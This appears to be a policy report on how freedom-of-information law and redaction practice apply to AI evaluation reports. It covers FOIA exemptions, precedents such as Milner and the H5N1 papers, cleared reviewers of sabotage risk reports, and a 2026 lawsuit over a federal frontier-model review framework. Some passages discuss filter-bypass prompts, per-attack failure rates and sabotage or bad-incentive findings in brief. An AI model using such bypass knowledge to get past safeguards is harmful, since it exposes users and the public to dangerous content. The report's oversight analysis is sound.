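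The mosaic argument suits AI evaluations. A low failure rate for one type of attack is reassuring, but a table covering twenty types shows an attacker where to start. However, almost any fact could be part of some mosaic. A requester can reduce the risk of refusal by asking for an overall figure, and can press the agency to explain what the combined facts would reveal. But if the explanation is plausible, the court won't order the agency to release even a small piece.

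### Secrecy statutes

Agencies can also use Exemption 3 to withhold unclassified information. The secrecy statute they rely on must either leave officials no choice about withholding or set specific criteria for it. If Congress passed the statute after October 2009, it must also cite Exemption 3 by its place in the code. The foreseeable-harm test doesn't apply, so the dispute is usually about whether the record fits the statute.

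| Statute | What it protects | What it might cover in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Threat information and defensive measures that companies share with the government under the act | Details of a software flaw or attack method that a model found |
| Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 | Security information about critical infrastructure that companies voluntarily give to the Department of Homeland Security and ask it to protect | A finding about a model's ability to attack a particular power grid |
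| Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Information that companies supply for export licensing, unless release is in the national interest | Test results attached to a license application |
| Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 | Which registered laboratories hold listed pathogens and toxins, and how they secure them | Almost nothing, because a model's answers are not laboratory registrations |

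None of these statutes clearly covers a general score for hacking or virology. The law on sharing cyber-threat information is the most useful to developers, but it keeps expiring. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists exemption from FOIA among the law's protections. The law lapsed from September 30 to November 12, 2025, and again for several days in early 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026).

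The law is now due to expire on December 11, 2026. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported that 35 business groups had asked Congress for a ten-year extension, partly because AI systems can now find and exploit flaws quickly. The House defense bill included one, but the Senate's did not. Information that companies shared while the law was in force stays protected after it expires. A developer that finds a serious flaw during a lapse is less certain that its report would be protected, and may hesitate to make one.

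### Milner and the gap it left

Some information is dangerous to publish but is neither classified nor covered by a secrecy statute. For thirty years, agencies withheld much of it under Exemption 2, which exempts an agency's "internal personnel rules and practices". Courts had stretched those words to protect any mainly internal record that could help someone break the law, a reading lawyers called "High 2".

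Glen Milner, who lived near a naval base in Washington State, asked the Navy for the data and maps it used in storing explosives there, which showed how far apart to keep munitions so that one explosion would not set off another. The Navy said that release would endanger the base and its neighbors, and two lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Milner in *Milner v. Department of Navy* (2011). Justice Elena Kagan explained that "personnel" refers to staff matters, so FOIA's Exemption 2 covers only employee relations and human resources. She acknowledged that some of the information might be dangerous, but said the Navy could try Exemption 7, which covers law-enforcement records, and the government could ask Congress for help if no exemption fitted.

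Agencies quickly found other grounds for withholding records. *Government adapts to loss of “High 2” exemption*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, reported that agencies' use of Exemption 2 had fallen 69 percent since fiscal year 2009, but that they seemed no more willing to release the material. Congress also let the Defense Department withhold unclassified information about weaknesses in its critical infrastructure, including data on explosives, unless the public interest in releasing it outweighs the interest in withholding it.

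That fix doesn't help a civilian agency that tests AI. If the agency writes 200 unclassified questions about making a pathogen more infectious, Exemption 4 may not apply because no company supplied them. Exemption 7 protects law-enforcement records whose release could endanger someone's life, and in 2014 the D.C. Circuit applied it to maps showing which areas would flood if a dam on the Rio Grande failed. But the body that held those maps was responsible for the dam's security. An agency that measures AI models would find it harder to call its work law enforcement.

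The gap gives officials a strong reason to classify whole evaluations to protect a few hazardous pages. A legislature could remove that reason by protecting test questions, successful attack prompts and instructions for causing harm under a narrow statute that cites Exemption 3. The statute should explicitly exclude scores and conclusions from that protection.

### Five findings

Suppose a US agency has tested a new model's abilities in biology and hacking, and an official has classified the agency's report. The developer has also given the agency results from tests it ran itself, without a government contract. A requester asks for five findings.

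The simplest finding to test is whether the model crossed a danger threshold. The agency's best precedent is a 1985 case in which the D.C. Circuit let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold the number of attackers a nuclear plant should be able to defeat. Attackers could have used the figure to decide how large a force to send, and it made no difference that a similar estimate might already be public. An AI agency could argue that hostile states would learn from official confirmation which model was worth stealing. The requester would reply that a yes-or-no answer doesn't reveal any method, and that OpenAI itself announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. That is a good argument for publishing, but a court would probably still let the agency withhold the government's finding. The agency would have much more trouble withholding the developer's finding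 on security grounds, because the agency doesn't own or control that finding.

A numerical score gives the agency a slightly stronger case for refusal. The D.C. Circuit has let the Army keep compiled ratings of its units' combat readiness secret, and a series of AI scores could similarly show how fast American models are improving and what the government can measure. The requester could reply that a score doesn't reveal the questions, and that Anthropic published its model's virology scores without apparent damage. The outcome probably depends on the test. A requester should be able to get a score on a public benchmark that anyone can run, because it is hard to describe any damage from releasing it, but probably not a score on the government's own secret test. It therefore makes sense to request the two separately.

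The case for keeping the test questions secret is strong on the merits as well as in law, because publishing them could help an attacker and spoil the test. The requester can argue that questions from a textbook are basic science, which the order doesn't allow officials to classify unless it clearly relates to national security. That argument might get a few general questions released, but a court would almost certainly protect the rest. If nobody had classified the questions, the agency might have to release even the dangerous ones under *Milner*.

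A software flaw is just as sensitive until it is patched. The sharing law of 2015 may protect the details if the developer reported them, and the agency can classify details it found itself if they relate to national security. The agency might also want to use the flaw. In 2017 a judge let the FBI withhold the seller and price of a tool for breaking into a phone, since disclosure could have made it harder to get into terrorists' phones later. The requester's best reply is that the details are of little use to an attacker once the software's maker has fixed the flaw and most users have installed the fix. A court would uphold secrecy until then, and officials could set the classification to end when the flaw is repaired. Meanwhile the requester could ask how many serious flaws the model found and how many remain unpatched, though the agency may resist that too.

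The law and the merits diverge most over the safeguard's failure rate. In 2005 a federal judge let the Transportation Department withhold test data, minimum detection rates and false-alarm rates for airport explosive detectors, because the figures would expose weaknesses in security. An agency could make the same argument about a filter that misses 3% of dangerous requests. The comparison is weak in one respect, because an attacker can estimate a public chatbot's failure rate by trying hundreds of prompts, although the developer may notice and close the account, while someone carrying a bomb through an airport may get only one attempt and so has more use for a published rate. Customers and legislators would therefore learn more from publication than a determined attacker would. Even so, a judge who deferred in the usual way would probably let the agency withhold a rate from its own classified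 tests, especially one broken down by type of attack. The requester has a better chance of getting the overall rate that the developer measured, though a commercial objection could still block it.

### The British balancing test

A US court doesn't weigh the public interest under Exemption 1. The executive order allows officials to declassify information when the public interest in disclosure outweighs the need for protection, but only in "exceptional cases". Section 24 of Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 requires that weighing in every decision. The authority must show both that it needs to withhold the information to safeguard national security and that the public interest favors secrecy. The Information Commissioner and the tribunal can review both judgments.

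A minister can sign a certificate that conclusively establishes the security need to withhold the information, unless the tribunal finds that the minister had no reasonable grounds. The certificate doesn't settle whether the public interest favors disclosure. A requester can therefore accept that release carries some risk and still argue that the public needs to know about a dangerous model, an argument that would fail in a US court.

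The balance would be most likely to favor disclosing the threshold and the overall failure rate, since both matter to the public and neither explains how to cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute has already published average success rates for AI models on hacking tasks, which makes it harder to argue that every score is dangerous. The balance would still favor withholding test questions and unpatched flaws.

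Hacking results are harder to obtain because the National Cyber Security Centre, which may have helped with the test, is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. If it did help, the institute could withhold the result under section 23, which has no public interest test. An authority may also cite sections 23 and 24 as alternatives, without saying which applies, to avoid revealing whether an intelligence agency was involved. The requester then can't tell whether the authority weighed the public interest. A requester would therefore do well to start with biological tests that the institute ran itself.

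## Redacting an evaluation report without losing its finding

The duty of segregability does not specify which parts of an AI evaluation to release and which to withhold, and a careless redactor could release most of the pages but remove the one number that readers need. Whatever the legal ground for secrecy, someone has to choose the cuts by some standard and leave enough text to support the conclusion, and someone else should check the work. US officials struggled with these tasks when they restricted information about chemical plants in 1999 and bird flu in 2011.

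### Worst-case accidents at chemical plants

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Six years later Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make plants that handle large amounts of extremely hazardous chemicals submit risk management plans to the EPA. Each plan had to describe the worst accident the plant could have and a more likely one, and estimate how far the chemicals would spread and how many people lived within that distance. Congress meant the public to read the plans, partly so neighbors would talk to plant operators about safety.

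The plans were due in June 1999, and the EPA intended to put them online. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that terrorists could search a national database for the plants where an attack would kill the most people. They had less reason to worry about a nearby resident reading a single plan.

The *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) exempted the accident scenarios from FOIA. The EPA told plants that public access to them would be limited for a year while the government studied the problem and wrote new rules. Plants still had to hold a public meeting within 180 days and summarize their scenarios there, although small businesses could post a summary instead. The U.S. Code also excludes each plan's executive summary from its definition of restricted information.

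The EPA and the Department of Justice (2000) announced a compromise the following August. Most of each plan would go online, without the details most useful for choosing a target, such as the distance a release would travel. Anyone could read the full scenarios for up to ten plants a month on paper in one of 55 federal reading rooms, but could not photocopy them or take them away. People could also check online whether an accident at one or more plants could affect a given address. The monthly limit was a clever answer to the FBI's worry because it let people read about nearby plants but made compiling a national list very slow.

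Hardly anyone uses the reading rooms. The EPA's *Distribution of Offsite Consequence Analysis Information* reports 76 visits in 2016–2018, down from 227 in the previous reporting period. A later filing, the EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information*, reports 36 in 2022–2024, an average of one a month. The agency also contacted several state and local offices that receive the scenarios, and none had recorded a visit.

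The reading rooms were getting about ten visits a year in 2019. The EPA had expected a website with data from the plans to make most visits unnecessary, but the inconvenience of visiting probably also keeps people away. The Department of Justice asks visitors to its rooms to book at least seven days ahead and name the plants that interest them. Visitors then have to show photo identification and certify that they haven't exceeded the monthly limit. The address tool requires much less and drew 349 inquiries in 2019.

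A reading room for AI evaluations would probably draw just as few visitors, because anyone could read the full report but it would be no one's job to do so. A visitor who found a mistake would also have no copy to prove it. The public would benefit more if a few appointed experts read the whole report and published their opinion of it.

### The bird-flu papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely spreads between people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. That year two teams altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists commonly use to study how flu spreads in humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted his team's results to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies. The government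 asked an advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whether the journals should publish the results.

The board deliberated for five and a half weeks, in hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. In November it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but restrict access to the methods and data. It wanted to warn the world, without giving anyone a recipe, that H5N1 could cause a pandemic. The advice was not binding, but both journals held the papers back, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

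In February 2012 a panel convened by the World Health Organization supported full publication, according to the medical news site MDedge. The researchers presented unpublished data and revised their papers to clarify what the viruses could do. The board met again in late March and reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some corrections.

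NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. They disagreed first about whether any of the mutations described produced a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The majority thought none did, but the six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus appeared to be both, so his paper could help someone cause harm in the near term.

They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority thought that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in birds and other animals and choose which vaccines to stockpile. It also worried that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be hiding useful health information. The dissenters replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, that focusing on the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones, and that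 existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

The NIH accepted the board's advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The board still wanted to keep out only some additional information it had heard from Fouchier, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012). After four months of argument, a proposal to remove two whole methods sections had shrunk to a recommendation to leave out specific details that might help someone make a virus both lethal and airborne.

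The first plan also had a practical flaw. It relied on giving the methods to scientists and health officials who needed them, but in March the whole board was still calling for a secure way to do that. Without one, redaction would have kept the mutations from the people watching for them in poultry. An AI law that relies on cleared reviewers should set up the review before it allows redactions. It should also let whoever decides on redactions question the people who ran the tests, since the board changed its mind partly because the authors explained their results better.

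### Who cuts, and who checks the cuts

A cleared reviewer is an outside expert who reads the full report under a duty of confidentiality. The reviewer needs a government security clearance only if the report contains classified material. AI developers have begun to use such reviewers voluntarily. When Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage people's work, it gave METR all the text it had removed and asked whether the cuts were appropriate. METR (2025) found the cuts justified on balance.

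Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, now includes this arrangement. The company may cut text to obey the law, to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, or for other reasons. It promises to disclose every cut in the public version and aims to explain each one briefly. A reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and has 30 days to publish comments on the report and the cuts.

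However, the policy guarantees a full outside review only if two conditions are met. The report must cover a model that has reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, and it must be "significantly redacted", meaning that someone with only the public version couldn't meaningfully assess the conclusions. Anthropic could therefore heavily redact a report on biological risk without any guaranteed review, as long as its models fell short of the research threshold. The company's leaders and the trust that helps oversee it decide whether a report is significantly redacted. At least 200 employees see the full text and can object, which is a useful check, but they aren't independent of the company.

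METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, is the best example of a published opinion on specific redactions. Anthropic had removed five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR agreed that publishing any of them in full would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. But it thought that part of one passage could have been published, and that the public-safety label should also have mentioned operational security. The review gives readers who can't see the passages a reason to trust most of the redactions.

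The review also showed that checking redactions cannot reveal facts that were never in the report. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and some of the answers contained facts missing from even the full report. For example, an automated scan of the model's training tasks for bad incentives had failed on 4% of them, though a basic check by staff found nothing more worrying in those tasks than in the rest. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included each of these facts. A developer under pressure to redact less could leave information out of the report instead, so reviewers should also report important omissions.

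Even a complete report can fail to support its conclusion. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but only because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade body, has proposed a standard for biology. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information into what developers should publish, share only with trusted experts or keep private. Developers would share information more widely only when highly confident that doing so was safe. FOIA reverses that burden, since an agency must foresee harm before it withholds information. A legislature could adopt the Forum's tiers but keep FOIA's burden of proof, because almost nothing about biology can be proved harmless.

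The developer could mark its proposed cuts, giving a reason and a harmless description for each. An official at the regulator would accept a cut only if releasing the material would foreseeably help someone cause harm, spoil a test still in use or reveal a protected trade secret. A cleared reviewer would read everything the official had read and publish an opinion, and a requester who still disagreed could appeal.

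### A 40-page example

Suppose a developer writes a 40-page report on whether its new model could help people make biological weapons. The report concludes that the model gives people without scientific training little more help than an internet search does, and that the developer's filters block most dangerous requests. This example and all its figures are hypothetical.

| Part of the invented report | Publish | Publish after delay | Show to cleared reviewers | Withhold | Total pages |
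|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary and conclusion | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Threat scenarios and danger thresholds | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Test design and conditions | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Scores, comparison groups and uncertainty | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Test questions and answer key | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Transcripts | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Tests of the filters | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Reasons for the decision, with objections | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
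| Testers' names and contact details | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **20** | **5** | **11** | **4** | **40** |

The twenty public pages contain the claim, a summary of the evidence for it, and the developer's reasoning, including the views of staff who disagreed. They also include one page of transcript, in which the model refuses a request or answers a textbook question. Nothing in these pages would help anyone make a weapon.

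The five delayed pages are sensitive only temporarily. Two contain general biology questions, which the developer can publish once it retires the test. The other three show prompts that got past the filters, and the developer can publish them once it fixes the weakness.

Security researchers already delay publication in this way. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker meets the deadline, the team usually waits another 30 days for users to install the fix before publishing the details. Otherwise, it publishes them when the 90 days are up. Since 2025, the team has also announced the affected product and the deadline soon after reporting a flaw, so the public knows that a problem exists before learning how to exploit it.

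An AI developer could follow the same timetable for the three pages of prompts, but the reviewer should be able to extend the deadline, provided the extension is for a fixed period and announced publicly. Some weaknesses in filters are hard to fix completely, and exposing a weakness in a filter that guards biological information could be worse than exposing most software flaws.

The eleven pages for cleared reviewers contain material that stays sensitive but is important for judging the tests. Reviewers need the questions to see whether they are difficult and relevant, and the transcripts to see whether the graders marked them fairly. The page on test design contains details of the model's training that a competitor could copy, and the page on threat scenarios ranks the routes to a weapon that the developer worries about most.

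The developer would withhold only four pages from all outsiders. One lists the testers' names and contact details. The other three, one from the answer key and two from the transcripts, contain correct answers to the most dangerous questions. The drawback is that reviewers must trust the developer's grading of those answers. If they doubt it, a government scientist with the right clearance could check the three pages on the developer's premises.

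### What a reader needs to judge the claim

The page count is a poor measure of openness, because the developer could publish thirty pages of the invented report and still leave out the information that would show whether its claim was true. For a claim that a model offers little help with weapons, a reader needs at least:

1. The exact claim, and the result that would have disproved it, set before the tests began.
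2. The version of the model, the date of each test, and whether the filters were on.
3. The number of questions and participants, how the developer chose them and how it graded the answers.
4. The results, with their uncertainty and a comparison group.
5. How hard the testers tried to get the model to show what it could do, including the tools and number of attempts they allowed.
6. Tests that failed or that the developer left out, and any disagreement among the reviewers.

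The number of participants can determine whether a finding of no significant difference is evidence against a dangerous improvement. Suppose the developer gave people a written test of biological planning and set its danger threshold at an improvement of 10 percentage points. People using the model scored 34% on average and people using only the internet scored 31%, with a standard deviation of 15 points in each group. With 60 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +8 points, so the data are evidence against an improvement as large as 10. With 10 people per group, it runs from about −11 to +17. The developer could truthfully write "no significant difference" in both cases, but the smaller trial would not rule out a dangerous improvement. If a redactor removed the group sizes as "methods", readers could not tell which case applied.

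Developers often leave out such details without redacting anything. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from leading developers against STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. All three were weak on examples of test material and on testing conditions.

The date of a test matters because tests become too easy as models improve. In a review of Anthropic's chemical and biological findings on Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted that the newest automated test for the higher danger threshold appeared to date from an earlier model's system card, published in May. It urged Anthropic to develop new tests with outside help. A reviewer could not have made that criticism from a table of scores without dates.

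Large totals can also mislead, because readers can't work out how common a problem is without knowing what the developer counted. After Anthropic said it had found three security incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs, Rep. Casar's office asked which models, time period and types of test the figure covered, and whether those three were the only incidents.

### How redaction goes wrong

The most common failure is blanket removal, in which a redactor cuts a whole section because part of it is sensitive. Readers can often spot this because the redactor has also removed the description of the section. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists an "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can't tell what the appendix was about. In an extreme case, a request for the US rules on reviewing frontier models led to the release of wholly blank pages in 2026.

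Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contained a better-documented example. The company had its model Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft with internal documents and messages, and published the resulting review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the review criticized Anthropic for completely removing an incident that the model rated among the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models. The review suggested that the company could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair, though a developer's own model is hardly an independent reviewer.

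An abstract account of an incident could give the month, the kind of system involved, what the model did in general terms, how long staff took to notice and what they changed afterward. Even a list of what was removed helps. When a reader asked about METR's published evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR replied that the group had cut details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, and that none of these cuts had affected the conclusions. In the invented report, a one-page index could describe each of the 20 pages left out of the first public version, much as a Vaughn index does in court.

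The opposite mistake is to release facts that together reveal a secret. Suppose the invented report says that the filters failed on 3% of 1,000 dangerous prompts, with 200 prompts for each of five types of attack. The redactor publishes the failure rates for four types, which are 1%, 1%, 2% and 1%, and blacks out the fifth. A reader can multiply the overall rate by 1,000 to get 30 failures, subtract the 10 in the four published categories, and find that the fifth type of attack succeeded 20 times out of 200. An attacker also learns from the redaction which of the five rates the developer most wanted to hide.

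The redactor could have avoided this by publishing only the overall rate or by merging the fifth type with another. Merging it with the type that failed 2% of the time would give a combined rate of 6%, and nobody could recover the separate figures from that. Readers would still learn that some attacks worked much better than others.

Separate releases can cause the same problem. If a regulator blacks out a score that the developer left in an earlier system card, a reader can recover it by comparing the two documents. Sometimes the redaction itself is faulty. In 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, filed a court document whose redacted passages readers could recover by copying and pasting the text.

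Before release, someone who has not seen the full report should try to recover the redacted parts from the public copy, earlier versions and anything else the developer or regulator has published. The same exercise can test an agency's mosaic argument, which is much weaker if the tester can't recover anything sensitive.

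## A live test: the 2026 request for the US frontier-model review rules

In August 2026 Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarianism in the United States, asked four federal offices for the rules under which the government reviews frontier models before release. By the end of October the government had sent it 132 almost entirely redacted pages and withheld 30 records in full, including the rules. The group did not ask for any developer's test results, but its request is still a good test of access law because rules that officials wrote should be easier to obtain than a company's evaluation file.

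### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House presented the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to set up a benchmark and a framework.

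The "classified benchmarking process" measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and sets a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models".

The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, and can give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other organizations receive it. The developer and the government then choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order subjects the government's access to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, and rules out using Section 3 to create mandatory licensing. It uses the word "classified" for the benchmarking process but not for the framework, a difference that became central to the lawsuit.

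Critics doubt that the framework is really voluntary. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) says the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes on June 12 to comply with an export-control directive, which led to a worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 returned first, for an undisclosed set of trusted partners, and the bureau lifted the controls on June 30. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit its new models to government-vetted partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

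The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find software flaws, check them and coordinate the patches. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE, on July 14, but did not disclose the participating companies, their terms or the program's legal basis. A senior official said the program would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapse.

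### The pause at the testing center

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had been publishing its evaluations of AI models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had directed the center to pause public reports on its model reviews until they had implemented the order.

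Some of the criticism came from the president's own party. On June 30, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He argues for publication on the grounds that it helps the United States keep its competitive edge (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

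The center still published some of its work. Its home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16 with weights that anyone can download. So the pause apparently either did not cover some work on Chinese models or did not last. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, pointed to a narrower gap in an August 13 letter asking the commerce secretary why the center had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026).

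The page's title shows that the center has also changed its name, though the GLM-5.2 assessment still has the old one. Anyone requesting its records should use both names.

### A finished framework, shown only to companies

On August 3 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The official explained that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, quoted in Protect Democracy's *Complaint*, 2026).

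Officials went over the framework with selected companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would get the details. But sources leaked some of them to Axios, whose *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, leaves out open models, and does not clearly define "state of the art". Other press reports collected by Protect Democracy described a high-security environment for the model during the 30-day review, with a log of everyone who used it and limits on access by the company's own employees.

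Companies that were not at the meeting complained that they knew too little about the review. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry concern that firms would not volunteer for it as a result. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) noted that much of the industry also did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were.

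Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to keep AI regulatory framework secret* drew a comparison with banking, where outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation. The comparison is good because bank regulators publish the standards behind their confidential examinations, while the White House was keeping the standards secret too.

### Four letters and a lawsuit

Protect Democracy sent its requests on August 7 to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Treasury. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) lists six categories of records. Three cover the framework's complete text, its legal authority, and the companies that had joined or that officials had invited or considered. The other three cover the terms, companies and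 legal authority of GOLD EAGLE.

The group's drafting is a useful model for other requesters. The letters identify the main document by the executive order behind it and the date officials said they had finished it, so nobody could reasonably claim to be unsure which record the group wanted. In its complaint, the group also said it was not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

The group said the records mattered because the public could not tell whether the government had legal authority to influence who may release or use a model, and could not rule out favoritism. The letters cite *Wall Street Journal* reporting that Trump took a close personal interest in company donations, but offer no evidence that a donation affected any decision about a model.

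Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, filed a separate request. He told The Daily Signal (*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026) that the cyber director's office and the agencies implementing the order had no executive privilege, and that final decisions like this one were "textbook public records".

Protect Democracy asked for expedited processing, which lets a requester skip the queue by showing a compelling need. A group qualifies if its main activity is disseminating information and there is an urgency to inform the public about something the government is doing. Agencies have ten calendar days to decide. The responses were poor:

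- The Office of the National Cyber Director replied on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". Protect Democracy treated this as a refusal to expedite, and appealed.
- The Office of Science and Technology Policy replied on the same day that the group had to deliver its request by other means. The group sent it again on August 25.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security and the Treasury did not reply within the ten days.

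On September 1 the group sued all four in the federal district court in Washington. It asked the court to order them to finish their searches by September 15 and hand over the records, with a Vaughn index of anything withheld, by September 30. At the time, the 2015 information-sharing law was also due to expire on September 30.

Protect Democracy conceded that such orders are uncommon in access cases, but cited several that judges had granted because the records would soon have lost their value. Examples included records on the legal justification for warrantless wiretapping, sought while Congress was holding hearings, and census records sought before the count closed. The group argued that the records it wanted were losing value even faster, since each new model could go through the review before anyone outside had read the rules. Its supporters included Josh Becker, a California state senator,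 according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). California legislators were facing votes on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

The complaint also compared the government with OpenAI, the company at the center of the Hugging Face breach. Within about six weeks of the breach, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research had published their own analysis of roughly 1,300 agent transcripts. Those investigators worked under the limits described earlier, but the public still learned more about the breach in that time than it had learned about the federal review.

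The lawsuit got a quick response, and by September 15 Protect Democracy had 132 pages, apparently from the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that nearly everything of interest was redacted, though the pages showed that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The office had met FOIA's 20-day deadline, counted from the second delivery, but disclosed nothing about the rules.

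On the same day, the two sides filed a joint status report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms that officials had given to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programs. It no longer asked for lists of the companies taking part. The narrower request left the agencies less excuse for delay but did not make them any more willing to release the remaining records.

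### The refusal of October 30

The Office of the National Cyber Director answered for all four defendants on October 30, twelve weeks after the original requests. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. If that agreement only set a schedule, as the group's lawyer had told Marcus to expect, the government could still claim exemptions.

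Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the Vaughn index that came with the letter:

| Record | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy statute), 5 (internal and privileged advice) |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
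| 27 emails and one letter to AI labs, naming trusted partners | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

Though short, the list made public the framework's title, date and length. The dates of the messages also showed that officials had begun clearing partners for early access five weeks before they finished the framework, and were still doing so in mid-September.

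### The seven-page framework

The strongest evidence against the national-security claim is the official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified. The executive order is also evidence against it, since it requires secrecy only for the benchmarking process. Before the refusal, Protect Democracy had argued that officials were unlikely to have shown a classified document to private companies.

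The government has answers to all of this. An anonymous remark to a reporter probably doesn't count as official acknowledgment, and an agency may classify a record after someone has requested it. Company staff may have had security clearances. The framework may also contain the classified threshold, or enough detail about it to help a hostile state work out what American testers look for. A judge would probably accept that reason for withholding particular passages.

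Withholding all seven pages is much harder to justify. The published order already describes the 30-day access period, the confidentiality terms and the selection of partners, so releasing any sentence in the framework that repeats those facts can't endanger anyone. A section on how a company applies for review should be just as harmless.

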